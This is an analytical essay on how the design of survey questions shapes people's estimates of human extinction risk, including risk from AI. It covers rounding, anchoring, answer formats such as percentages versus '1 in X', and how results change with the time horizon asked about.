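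Researchers can try to correct for excess 50s after collecting their data. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked at ways to redistribute them among other answers. Suppose 3% of respondents say 40, 12% say 50 and 2% say 60. Then roughly 9 or 10% of the sample are probably surplus 50s, which would add almost 5 points to the mean. That is a lot when the typical answer is 5%. But nobody knows what these people would have said if they had thought harder, so any correction has to make an assumption about their answers.

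In the 2018 Mechanical Turk survey, 13% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. They must have contributed at least 6.5 points to the mean of 16%, which would have been at most 11% without them. Some of them may have believed extinction was that likely, and others may have had no idea.

The blip at 50% probably doesn't explain Randle and Eckersley's high figures, though. Their respondents chose from explicit options, and the published shares decline fairly smoothly: 15% of respondents chose a probability of 30% or 40%, 14% chose 50% or 60%, and 10% chose 70% or more. These groups could hide a small spike at exactly 50%, but there is no sign of a large one.

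### Rounding and the bottom of the scale

People tend to give round numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is "pretty unlikely" will probably say 5% or 10%, and very few people will say 7%. The two 5% medians are therefore weaker evidence of similar opinions than they seem. If many people say 5%, the median can be 5% in both surveys even when the underlying opinions differ.

Rounding matters most near zero. In the 2018 survey's question about the next 50 years, 34% of people typed 0 and 19% typed 1, while only 5% typed a number in between. The box accepted decimals, so a person who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 could have typed 0.1. But most people don't think in decimals of a percent, and some won't know how to convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. Someone with that belief who types 1 instead overstates it tenfold.

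Sliders leave even less room for small probabilities. On a slider 10 centimetres long, everything below 1% falls within the first millimetre. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from the end, and 1 in a million is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Nobody can place a marker that precisely, and many sliders only record whole numbers. A linear scale works well for distinguishing 40% from 60%, but someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million and someone who thinks it is 1 in 500 must choose from the same one or two answers.

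People often judge a percentage by its position on the scale. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, an interview study, members of the public saw their estimated chance of getting breast or colon cancer within ten years. One participant was reassured because "it's not even 1%", and another because the number was "at the very bottom of the scale". When asked what would count as a high risk, participants gave answers from 0.5% to 60%. More than half said 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and more than half couldn't clearly explain their choice.

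So when people give a 1% chance of human extinction, they may mean that it is about as unlikely as anything can be. This might also explain why respondents in the 2018 survey seemed so sure of their answers. Their median confidence in their 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100, and the most common answer was 100, although 49 of the 395 said afterwards that they rarely or never thought about extinction. A commenter on the study suggested that someone could be sure that extinction is very unlikely, type 1% to express this, and then report total confidence in that figure.

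### Why errors near zero don't cancel out

If people believe something has a 50% chance of happening, careless answers will be too high about as often as too low, and the errors will mostly cancel out in a large sample. They don't cancel out for very unlikely events, because answers can be far too high but only slightly too low.

Suppose 100 people all think the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Ninety of them say so, five round up to 1%, and five answer 50% because they aren't paying attention. The mean is about 2.6%, more than 250 times what everyone believes. Mistakes in the other direction can't make up for this, since if five of the ninety typed 0 instead, the mean would fall by only 0.0005 percentage points.

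The median in this example is still 0.01%, but a median only protects against mistakes made by a minority. If 60 of the 100 people had rounded up to 1%, the median would have been 1%, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped.

Careless answers can't explain all of the high estimates. If everyone in Rethink Priorities' survey had thought the risk was practically zero, more than half of them would have had to answer 50% by mistake to produce the mean of 26%. The median of 15% is also hard to explain by rounding, since someone who rounded 0.1% up to a familiar number would probably say 1%, or perhaps 5%. Many respondents must have felt that AI extinction was a real possibility, even if they wouldn't have defended the exact figure.

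### Lists, bins and labels

Listing small probabilities makes them easier to choose, but people also infer from the list which answers are normal. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues demonstrated this in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. The highest option for one group was more than two and a half hours, while the lowest option for the other group was anything up to two and a half hours. In the first group, 16% said they watched for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

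Most people don't keep track of how much television they watch, so they guess. They assume the researchers know what is typical and have put it near the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks they watch a bit more than average will pick an answer a bit above the middle. People know much less about the chance of human extinction than about how much television they watch, so we should expect them to rely on the scale even more.

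Neither Greenberg's scale nor Randle and Eckersley's is neutral. Six of Greenberg's 18 options were below 1%, which suggests to respondents that a sensible person might choose one of them. Randle and Eckersley's scale had only one step below 10%, labelled "1 in 100", and someone who wanted a moderate-looking answer would have ended up at 30% or 40%. A scale with equal space for each factor of ten would make room for the small probabilities that a 0-to-100 scale crowds into its first millimetre, but if it ran from 1 in a million to certainty, it would also put 1 in 1,000 in the middle.

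Wide ranges, or "bins", also cause a problem when researchers turn the answers back into percentages, usually by assigning everyone in a bin its midpoint. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think the risk is 0.1%, while the other 20 choose a bin from 20% to 30%. If the lowest bin runs from 0 to 10%, the 80 people each count as 5%, so the mean is 9% and the median is 5%. If the lowest bin instead runs from 0 to 1%, they each count as 0.5%, and the same beliefs give a mean of 5.4% and a median of 0.5%, a tenth of the earlier median.

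Verbal labels can also push answers up. Randle and Eckersley labelled the 10% step "very slight possibility" and the 20% step "slight possibility". Many people who think extinction is a very slight possibility would not have given 10% unprompted. The label for 50% was "fairly good possibility", which someone could choose without thinking extinction was as likely as not.

In YouGov's British poll *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause of human extinction*, just 2% of people thought humanity would die out in the next 100 years. Yet 19% of Randle and Eckersley's British respondents had put the chance at 50% or more. Some of them chose exactly 50%, which is consistent with saying that humanity would survive, and opinions may have changed between the two surveys. But many of the 19% probably didn't expect humanity to die out.

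### Do less numerate people give higher estimates?

Numeracy is the ability to do everyday calculations, such as turning 1 in 1,000 into 0.1%. People who struggle with this will probably give higher estimates of extinction risk. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that people with low numeracy and less education were more likely to answer 50%, because they were more likely not to know the chances. For a very unlikely event, each extra answer of 50% raises the average.

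The effect could be large. If 20% of less numerate people answer 50% because they have no idea, those answers contribute 10 points to their group's mean. If 5% of more numerate people do the same, their answers contribute 2.5 points. The less numerate group would then look far more frightened of extinction, even if everyone with an opinion gave the same estimate.

But the evidence for this is indirect, since Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked about people's own deaths and their result concerns the use of 50%, not the average estimate. Studies also disagree about who answers 50. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2000 that the blip at 50 was stronger among less numerate people, but in the later experiment with the intelligence report, people who answered 50 were no less numerate than the rest. They were also slightly older, whereas the earlier work had found more 50s among the young.

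Extinction surveys could test this by including a few arithmetic questions and comparing the estimates of people who answer them correctly with those of people who don't. The 2018 survey excluded anyone who typed a percentage above 100, but this catches only impossible answers. Someone who believes the chance of human extinction is 1 in 1,000 but types 10 by mistake would pass the check and be counted as estimating 10%.

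## Why did asking for "1 in X" turn 2% into 1 in 30 million?

A percentage box makes small probabilities awkward to write, so some people who answer 1% or 2% may mean something much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, asked its public respondents again in a format that makes tiny numbers easy to write, and their median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Little could have happened between the two surveys to justify such a large change, so the way of asking must have caused most of it. But the institute changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which of them mattered.

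### The same people, asked twice

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The researchers thought examples of events with known probabilities might help, so the follow-up survey gave respondents ten, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of each outcome the survey asked about by filling in the X in "1 in X".

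| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as 1 in X | Factor between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

They also gave much lower chances of a catastrophe.

AI extinction is 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning if its chance is 2%, but only one-hundredth as likely if its chance is 1 in 30 million.

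The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, though. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half in the follow-up. This could be partly luck, because medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's answers do. But it would make sense if people have some idea of how AI compares with other dangers and very little idea of what number to give any of them.

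The median can also fall this far when nearly half of the group doesn't change its answer. Suppose that 51 people out of 100 first say 2% and the other 49 say 20%. In the follow-up, the 51 switch to 1 in 30 million, while the 49 stick with 20%, which they write as 1 in 5. The median falls from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but the mean only falls from 10.8% to 9.8%. The real answers were surely more varied, but the people who moved the median may mostly have been those who already thought extinction very unlikely and had written 1% or 2% because they had nothing smaller to choose.

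### Format, examples and repetition

The institute switched from percentages to 1-in-X and added the examples at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. Being asked twice may also have contributed, because some people will conclude that their first answer was too high if a researcher repeats the question after showing them a list of rare events. A control group that answered in percentages both times would have shown how much of the drop came from repetition.

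Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute published its results in July 2023, a critic commenting on its post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* called the drop "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias". The critic thought the bias worked in both directions, since people who see a percentage box will look for an answer between 1 and 99. The critic also expected the drop to persist even if respondents saw very few examples of rare events. Another commenter thought the long list of examples had more influence and offered to make a small bet on it.

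An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said the staff had thought a lot about framing effects when they designed the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this one. Its size seemed to have surprised all of them. The employee suspected the effect was smaller among the tournament's own participants, who were more used to thinking about probability or about these risks.

The commenter who had offered the bet also proposed an experiment. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning and 0.00001% for a newborn becoming president. The other group would see examples in the 1-in-X format, but only of fairly common things, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The first group should give tiny answers and the second much larger ones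 if the examples matter most, and the reverse should happen if the format matters most.

| | No examples | Common examples | Examples down to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage format | 2% (first survey) | | Proposed |
| 1-in-X format | | Proposed | 1 in 30 million (follow-up) |

The format and the examples might reinforce each other. Someone who has just read "1 in 10 million" only has to change a digit to write "1 in 30 million", whereas in a percentage box they would have to work out 0.0000033. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to all six cells. Two groups would be enough if one cause accounted for nearly all of the difference.

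Health researchers already run experiments like this. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, researchers randomly assigned participants to see a risk of 12% or 0.1%, as a percentage or a frequency, on a linear or logarithmic scale. Testing all eight combinations let them separate the effect of the numbers' format from the effect of the scale.

### How much the examples explain

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is obviously irrelevant. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among people who saw the 65. The examples in the follow-up survey probably influenced answers more than the wheel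 did, because they came from the researchers and were meant to help people answer.

The institute has some direct evidence of this pull. Karger told Rodriguez that when the researchers surveyed the public again without the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger thought these people might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or might be using the bottom number to say that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the researchers ended the list.

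People can also give tiny answers when they choose from a list instead of filling in a blank after "1 in". One of Greenberg's surveys used a list and had a median of 1 in 10 million. But his other surveys had higher medians, so offering tiny probabilities doesn't always produce a tiny median.

If 1 in 10 million was the rarest example in the follow-up, more than half of the respondents gave a probability lower than any of the examples, so copying can't be the whole explanation. These respondents may have compared extinction with the examples and judged it less likely than all of them.

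The lightning and presidency examples describe common events that are unlikely to happen to any particular person, whereas extinction would happen to everyone or no one. The 1 in 300,000 is one person's chance of dying from lightning, which among eight billion people amounts to roughly 27,000 eventual deaths. Somebody always becomes president, and each newborn's chance is tiny only because there are so many newborns. Lightning kills people every year and human extinction has never happened, so a respondent might naturally conclude that extinction is less likely than 1 in 300,000. That respondent would be comparing how often the two events happen in the world, when the 1 in 300,000 is the risk to one person.

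Examples can still be useful, and they don't always push answers down. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people and moved up to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000, so the example had turned an estimate at least 20 times too low into a very good one. This was one person and one question, but a thoughtful person using the 1-in-X format had first guessed much too low with no example to pull the answer down.

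The lightning figure helped because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. Few people know anything comparable about AI extinction, so they have less knowledge to counter the influence of the number itself.

### Why percentages aren't neutral either

Asking for a percentage also influences the answer, so the first survey did not record what people thought independently of the question's format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the critic pointed out that percentages usually describe events with a chance of between 5% and 95%, such as a party winning an election, while people meet odds like one in a million when they read about lotteries. Each format therefore suggests what sort of event the question is about before anyone has thought about AI.

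Whole percentages also make it hard to give very low estimates, while the 1-in-X format makes it hard to give high ones. Both formats offer 100 whole-number answers from 1% upwards, but below 1% the only whole percentage is zero, whereas X can be as large as the respondent likes. Above 50%, the only whole-number answer in the 1-in-X format is "1 in 1", or 100%. Someone who thinks extinction is 80% likely would have to write "1 in 1.25", which very few people would think of.

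The first survey may also have contained more specific anchors. The tournament's background material included earlier expert estimates where they existed, and the public respondents reportedly saw such material too. If so, some of them had read an expert's percentage before they gave their own.

Taking away all the numbers doesn't solve the problem. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked cancer specialists to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with how little guidance the line gave them, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, but the disease, a cancer of the oesophagus, is so rare in the Netherlands that the specialists found this very hard or impossible. Asking them to choose between lotteries took too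 long. If cancer specialists need reference points to estimate risks in their own field, the public will surely need them to estimate the risk of human extinction.

Research on weather forecasts also doesn't clearly favor either probabilities or frequencies. According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), one group of researchers found that people understood a forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, which contradicted earlier work. In another series of experiments, the format mattered much less than whether the forecast suited the decision people had to make. These studies tested how well people understand a probability they are given, which is easier than coming up with one. Even so, they make it less plausible that a change of format could move answers by a factor of 600,000 without the examples.

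### What people do with a very large X

The "1 in X" format may help partly because of how people think about large numbers. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* explains that the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than that between 1,010 and 1,020. Proportions work differently because they have a limit at both ends, and people often notice small differences best near those limits. For example, the step from 99% to 100% feels bigger than from 50% to 51%.

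Going from 1% to 0% in a percentage box feels like a big step, because it means declaring extinction impossible. Someone who isn't willing to do that may stay at 1%, however small they think the risk is. When the same person fills in X, which can be any whole number, however large, they face no similar step between a thousand and a million, or between a million and a billion, because these all just seem like big numbers and adding three zeros is easy.

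People also use "one in a million" as an expression for something rare, such as a lucky escape or a wonderful friend, without meaning the number literally. The critic in the comments suspected that some people want to say that AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and that they write very different numbers for this depending on the format. The critic also observed that 0.1% feels like a low estimate of extinction risk, while 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one, although they are the same. If so, a person who wants their answer to sound low can write 0.1% in one format but has to write a number much larger than 1,000 in the other.

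Some respondents may have misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against asking readers to compare "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because they may take the bigger number for the bigger risk and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake and thought the risk of extinction was high would enter a very large X, which the survey would record as a very low probability.

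Probably too few people read the scale backwards to explain the median. The respondents were college graduates, and the examples they saw made it fairly obvious that a larger X means a rarer event. The institute could check, since it asked the same people twice. If those who gave the highest percentages in the first survey also tended to give the largest X in the follow-up, many of them must have misread the scale.

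The same guide says that frequencies can be more useful than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But this advice is about frequencies with the same denominator, such as 3 in 100,000 and 40 in 100,000, which are easy to compare because only the first number changes. With extinction there is no natural group of 100,000 to count, so a respondent would have to imagine 100,000 copies of the world and guess in how many of them humans go extinct by 2100.

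### Is the low figure what people really believe?

Sceptics of AI risk might say that the follow-up revealed the public's real opinion, and that the 2% was a result of asking for a percentage. They could argue that respondents knew more the second time, because they had seen what a probability of 1 in 300,000 looks like, and that they now had an easy way to write a small number.

There is some support for the first half of this argument. Experiments going back to the 1940s have found that people, even professors of mathematics or statistics, tend to overestimate low probabilities. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, Morris (2023) describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people mostly ignore very unlikely events but, once asked about one, treat it as much likelier than it is. Stan Pinsent, who commented on the post, thought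 that people whose true estimate is 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, and that the opposite mistake is much rarer, because hardly anyone has to think about probabilities that small. This suggests that 2% could be well above what many respondents would say after more thought.

This doesn't mean they believe the chance is 1 in 30 million. A settled belief shouldn't depend on which examples are on the list, yet some people's answers followed the bottom of the list when the institute shortened it. Such a low estimate would also seem inconsistent with other surveys. In most years since 2023, around 40% of Americans have told YouGov that they are concerned about AI ending the human race. Those are different respondents, and concern isn't a probability, but hardly anyone worries about a risk a hundred times smaller than their own chance of dying from lightning.

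The low figures also look implausible as estimates. If humanity faced a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction every 78 years, the time from the survey to 2100, it would last more than a billion years on average, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. A common estimate of the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity is around 1 in a million per century. That would make asteroids alone more than ten times as dangerous as the median respondent thought all causes were together. An answer too low to account for asteroids, let alone nuclear war or engineered diseases, doesn't look like the result of careful thought about how humanity might end, though people can sincerely believe implausible things.

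A researcher could find out by showing people both of their answers and asking, "You said 2%, which makes this 6,000 times as likely as your being killed by lightning. You also said 1 in 30 million, which makes it a hundred times less likely. Which is closer to what you think?" Some people would pick one, and many would probably settle somewhere in between. Others would say they only meant "very unlikely" both times and never believed either number.

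Another test is whether an answer predicts what people do. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites research on flu vaccination in which answers given in words seemed to predict behaviour better than answers on a percentage scale. The Dutch researchers therefore asked homeowners to rate their chance of a flood on a seven-point verbal scale, and separately asked for a more precise estimate. A survey on AI could check whether people's percentages or their 1-in-X answers better predict whom they vote for, what they give money to or how they answer a question about pausing AI development. If the 1-in-X answers predicted none of these, it would be hard to argue that they reflected people's real beliefs.

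### Better ways to ask about tiny probabilities

The difference between two tiny probabilities can matter a great deal for policy. Morris gives the example of forecasters who can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that governments should then treat an expert's 0.000001% estimate of the risk of a catastrophe as though it were 0.001%, which is a thousand times larger. If forecasters can learn to tell the two apart, governments won't have to be so cautious about every technology with a tiny estimated risk.

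The institute mainly proposes asking people for comparisons, so that they don't have to write a decimal or a string of zeros. People first see an event of known probability, such as death by lightning, and say whether the risk in question is more or less likely. The next question uses a more common or rarer event, depending on the answer. With seven examples, each ten times rarer than the one before, three questions can show which two examples a person's estimate falls between. But the first example could still act as an anchor, so a careful survey would start some people with a coin toss and others with the chance of becoming president, and check that both groups give similar estimates. The examples should also include some one-off events, so that respondents don't compare extinction only with misfortunes that happen to somebody every week.

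Pinsent suggested first asking people for the order of magnitude, by having them choose a range such as 1% to 10% or 0.1% to 1%, and then having them narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. But the researchers would still have to decide where the list of ranges ends, and people tend to assume that the middle of a list is normal. If the list runs from certainty to 1 in a billion, the middle is about 1 in 30,000. If it stops at 1 in 10,000, the middle is 1 in 100.

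A logarithmic scale has much the same effect, because it gives each factor of ten equal space on a line. If 1 in 10 is at 1 and 1 in 100 is at 2, then 2% (1 in 50) is at about 1.7 and 1 in 30 million is at about 7.5. In 2000 the physician Steven Woloshin and colleagues proposed a compromise for medical surveys, an ordinary scale from 0 to 100% with a magnifying glass over the bottom end that spreads out probabilities below 1% on a logarithmic scale. But the magnifying glass draws attention to very low probabilities, so it probably encourages some people to choose them.

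People often misunderstand logarithmic scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites one study in which even experts misread them and another in which people had particular trouble with negative exponents such as 10⁻⁴. Someone who sees 1.7 and 7.5 on such a scale may well think the second event is about four times as unlikely as the first. The paper suggests labels that grow at the same rate as the risk. If each level is five times as likely as the one below, the labels would be 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. With a similar aim, Ritchie (2005) proposed in *The Improbability Scale* a single scale for scientific risks in general, to replace the mixture of exponents and phrases like "one part in a thousand" that the public usually has to decipher.

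Whatever the format, a survey can show people what their answers imply and let them change their minds. Pinsent gave the example of someone who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The survey would show that natural pandemics then make up 80% of the total, which many people wouldn't have intended. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers the same number in more than one format, and a questionnaire could do this automatically. If someone typed 2%, it would display "1 in 50" next to their answer, and if they typed 30,000,000, it would display "0.0000033%".

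Researchers could also test how well people handle small probabilities. Pinsent suggested excluding people who handle them badly, or giving their answers less weight. Some economists have asked people to estimate how many Americans out of 1,000 have red hair, then how many out of 10,000, and excluded anyone whose second number wasn't ten times the first. This would remove a lot of noise from a survey on extinction, but the people left would no longer represent the public. It would be better to keep everyone and publish separate results for those who pass and those who fail.

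None of these proposals can be tested on extinction, because nobody knows the right answer. Karger proposes testing them on questions whose answers researchers know, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, and using whichever method works best. Morris adds two tests for skilled forecasters with a good incentive to be accurate. Their answers about tiny probabilities should be consistent with one another, and they should get the right answers in simulated worlds where researchers have set the probabilities.

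A method that works for lightning might still fail for AI, because there are records of lightning deaths but none of human extinction. Karger proposed asking questions that fall between the two, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in 50 years' time. People could use past data to answer, but would also have to think about how technology might change the risk.

Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, has led a large experiment on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. In the September 2024 interview with Rodriguez, Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but that the result might not hold up because only a few hundred people had answered so far. By November 2025 the institute had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about the tournament's short-term accuracy, the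 forecasting ability of language models and its new expert panel, LEAP, but none of its post titles there was about how to ask people for small probabilities.

Researchers from the institute have compared answer formats for more ordinary questions. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities in two formats over seven surveys. Each person answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped. A survey on extinction could borrow this design by having half of the respondents start with percentages and the other half with 1-in-X, then switching. If the people who began with 1-in-X went up to 2% when they switched to percentages, the examples and the repetition couldn't be the main reason for the institute's result.

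## Does the time horizon change the answer?

Two Anthropic employees put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%. Toby Ord's estimate for AI is also 10%, but over about a century. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a century is about 1% over ten years, so the employees' estimate implies a yearly risk roughly ten times Ord's.

Most of the recent polls don't specify a time period, so we can't compare their results with either figure. YouGov, Politico and Quinnipiac all asked about AI ending or threatening humanity without saying by when. Questions about concern and questions answered in words often leave out the period, while surveys that ask for a percentage usually include one.

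YouGov's older poll on nine threats suggests that a deadline matters a lot. In that poll, 34% of Americans thought human extinction from any cause was at least somewhat likely within 100 years. With no deadline, 70% said the same about nuclear weapons alone, and 44% about AI. One cause can't be more likely than all causes together over the same period, so many respondents were probably thinking beyond the next century, and naming a cause probably also made extinction easier to imagine.

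Some questions name a period but don't ask for a probability. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed public awareness of AI risk since December 2022, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction "within the next 100 years", from most to least probable. As with YouGov's list of threats, the answers show only how AI ranks against other threats.

### From a century to a year

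Let h be the chance of extinction in any one year, assuming humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − h. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of extinction within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. A total risk R over T years therefore corresponds to a yearly risk of h = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T).

The XPT's public respondents gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. If the risk were constant over the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, it would be about 0.026% a year.

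| Period | Chance of extinction at 0.026% a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.026% |
| 10 years | 0.26% |
| 50 years | 1.3% |
| 78 years | 2% |
| 500 years | 12% |
| 2,700 years | 50% |

Someone who believed in this constant risk could tell one pollster that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction and tell another, who gave no deadline, that it is more likely than not to do so.

For a risk this small, dividing 2% by 78 years gives almost the same yearly figure as the formula. For larger risks, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years overstates the total. A 1% yearly risk over 100 years gives a total risk of 63%, not 100%, because extinction can happen only once.

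Yearly figures can make a large risk look negligible. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the forecasts of the XPT's participants into yearly risks. The median for AI was 0.0129% a year, which is about 1% by 2100. The 95th percentile was 0.593% a year, which is a 37% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100.

### Why the risk from AI is unlikely to be constant

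A constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for AI, though a reasonable one for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth next year as in 2090. The AI systems people fear most don't exist yet, or didn't when most of these surveys took place. Much of the argument in the XPT was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe.

If the yearly risk changes, the chance of survival is the product of each year's chance of survival, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) and so on, where h₁ is the risk in the first year. Different paths can lead to the same total. For example, if the risk by 2100 is 2% but the yearly risk doubles every ten years, the first ten years carry a risk of about 0.009%, compared with 0.26% if the yearly risk is constant. About half of the total risk falls in the last ten years.

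The risk could also be concentrated in one period. Some people expect a dangerous transition, after which humanity will have either lost control of AI or learned to keep it safe. If the whole 2% fell between 2034 and 2050, the right answer would be 0% by 2033 and 2% by 2050, 2100 or 2500. So someone who gives the same answer for 50 years and for 500 may have considered the time horizon carefully.

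A peak also makes it harder to compare answers given in different years. In April 2023, someone who expected all the danger to fall between 2034 and 2050 should have answered 0% to a question about the next ten years. In December 2026, the next ten years include part of that period, so the same person should give a higher answer even if their views haven't changed. A question with a fixed date, such as 2050, avoids this problem, although the period it covers gets shorter every year.

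A later deadline can't lower the chance of extinction, but some people may break even this rule when they give estimates. One XPT participant complained that other forecasters had given events a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

### What people say about ten, fifty and five hundred years

The 2018 Mechanical Turk survey, which had people type a percentage, asked about extinction from any cause over three periods.

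| Period | Median | Mean | Share answering 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 30% |

People clearly took the period into account. They were also less confident about longer periods, and median confidence fell from 80 out of 100 for 50 years to 57 for 500 years.

If the risk were constant, a 5% chance of extinction over 100 years would imply 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The median answer for 500 years was close to that, at 20%, but the median for 50 years was only 1%. Taken literally, the medians imply that the second half of the next 100 years is about four times as dangerous as the first half, and that the annual risk then falls by roughly half. I doubt that many respondents believed this. Rounding could easily have produced the pattern, since 1, 5 and 20 are all convenient numbers.

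The means rise much more slowly. At a constant risk, 8% over 50 years would become 57% over 500, almost twice the actual mean of 29%. But a mean can level off even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose one person in ten sees an 80% chance of extinction within 50 years and everyone else puts the chance at zero over any period. The mean is 8% for 50 years and can't rise above 10% for longer periods, because the worried person can't go above 100%.

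Each person answered for all three periods, which probably made their answers more consistent. Someone who has just typed 5% for 100 years will see that their answer for 500 years should be higher, even if they would have typed 5% had they been asked only about 500 years. The survey put the periods in random order, so a commenter suggested comparing only each person's first answer, given before they had seen another period.

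In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with answers in words rather than numbers. It had noticed that YouGov's question gave no time limit, so some of YouGov's respondents might have been thinking of the very distant future. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Respondents seem to have answered both versions, so this difference too may be larger than it would be if separate groups had each answered one.

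Some people may have understated the chance of extinction within ten years to avoid sounding unhinged, so Rethink Priorities also asked respondents what share of the population would call extinction in that period at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap might mean that a few people hid their own view, or that people overestimate how worried others are. Either way, few Americans seem to have expected AI to cause human extinction by 2033.

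The different periods also explain why 66% of people called AI extinction "not at all likely" in April, but half gave it a 15% chance or more in June, when Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage. The 66% is for the next ten years, while the June question covered the period to 2100. For the next fifty years, 46% said "not at all likely", which is compatible with half giving 15% or more by 2100.

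The two polls are fairly consistent. If the yearly risk is constant, a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 means about a 2% chance over ten years and 10% over fifty. The typical respondent in April chose "not at all likely" for ten years and "only slightly likely" for fifty, which are reasonable descriptions of 2% and 10%. This removes one reason to doubt the 15% estimate but doesn't make it reliable.

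### How forecasters spread the risk over the century

Every XPT participant was asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The medians below for superforecasters and AI specialists come from the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar. The last three columns give the average yearly risk implied by each group's medians for each successive period.

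| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly, 2023–2030 | Yearly, 2031–2050 | Yearly, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Public respondents | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The superforecasters' yearly risk rises throughout. If they had spread their 0.38% evenly over the years, they would have given about a 0.04% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, roughly 400 times their estimate. The specialists' yearly risk rises steeply after 2030 and falls slightly after 2050, which is consistent with expecting the most dangerous years around the middle of the century. But these rates come from group medians and may not describe any individual forecaster.

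A survey after the tournament supports this difference between the groups. It asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which puts most of the risk in the 22nd century. The specialists' medians were 6% and 7%, which puts nearly all of it before 2100. But only 23 specialists answered. When the question instead assumed an economic transformation, with world output growing by more than 15% in a year, the specialists' medians were 3% and 5%, so the evidence for a peak is weaker than it appears from the AGI answers alone.

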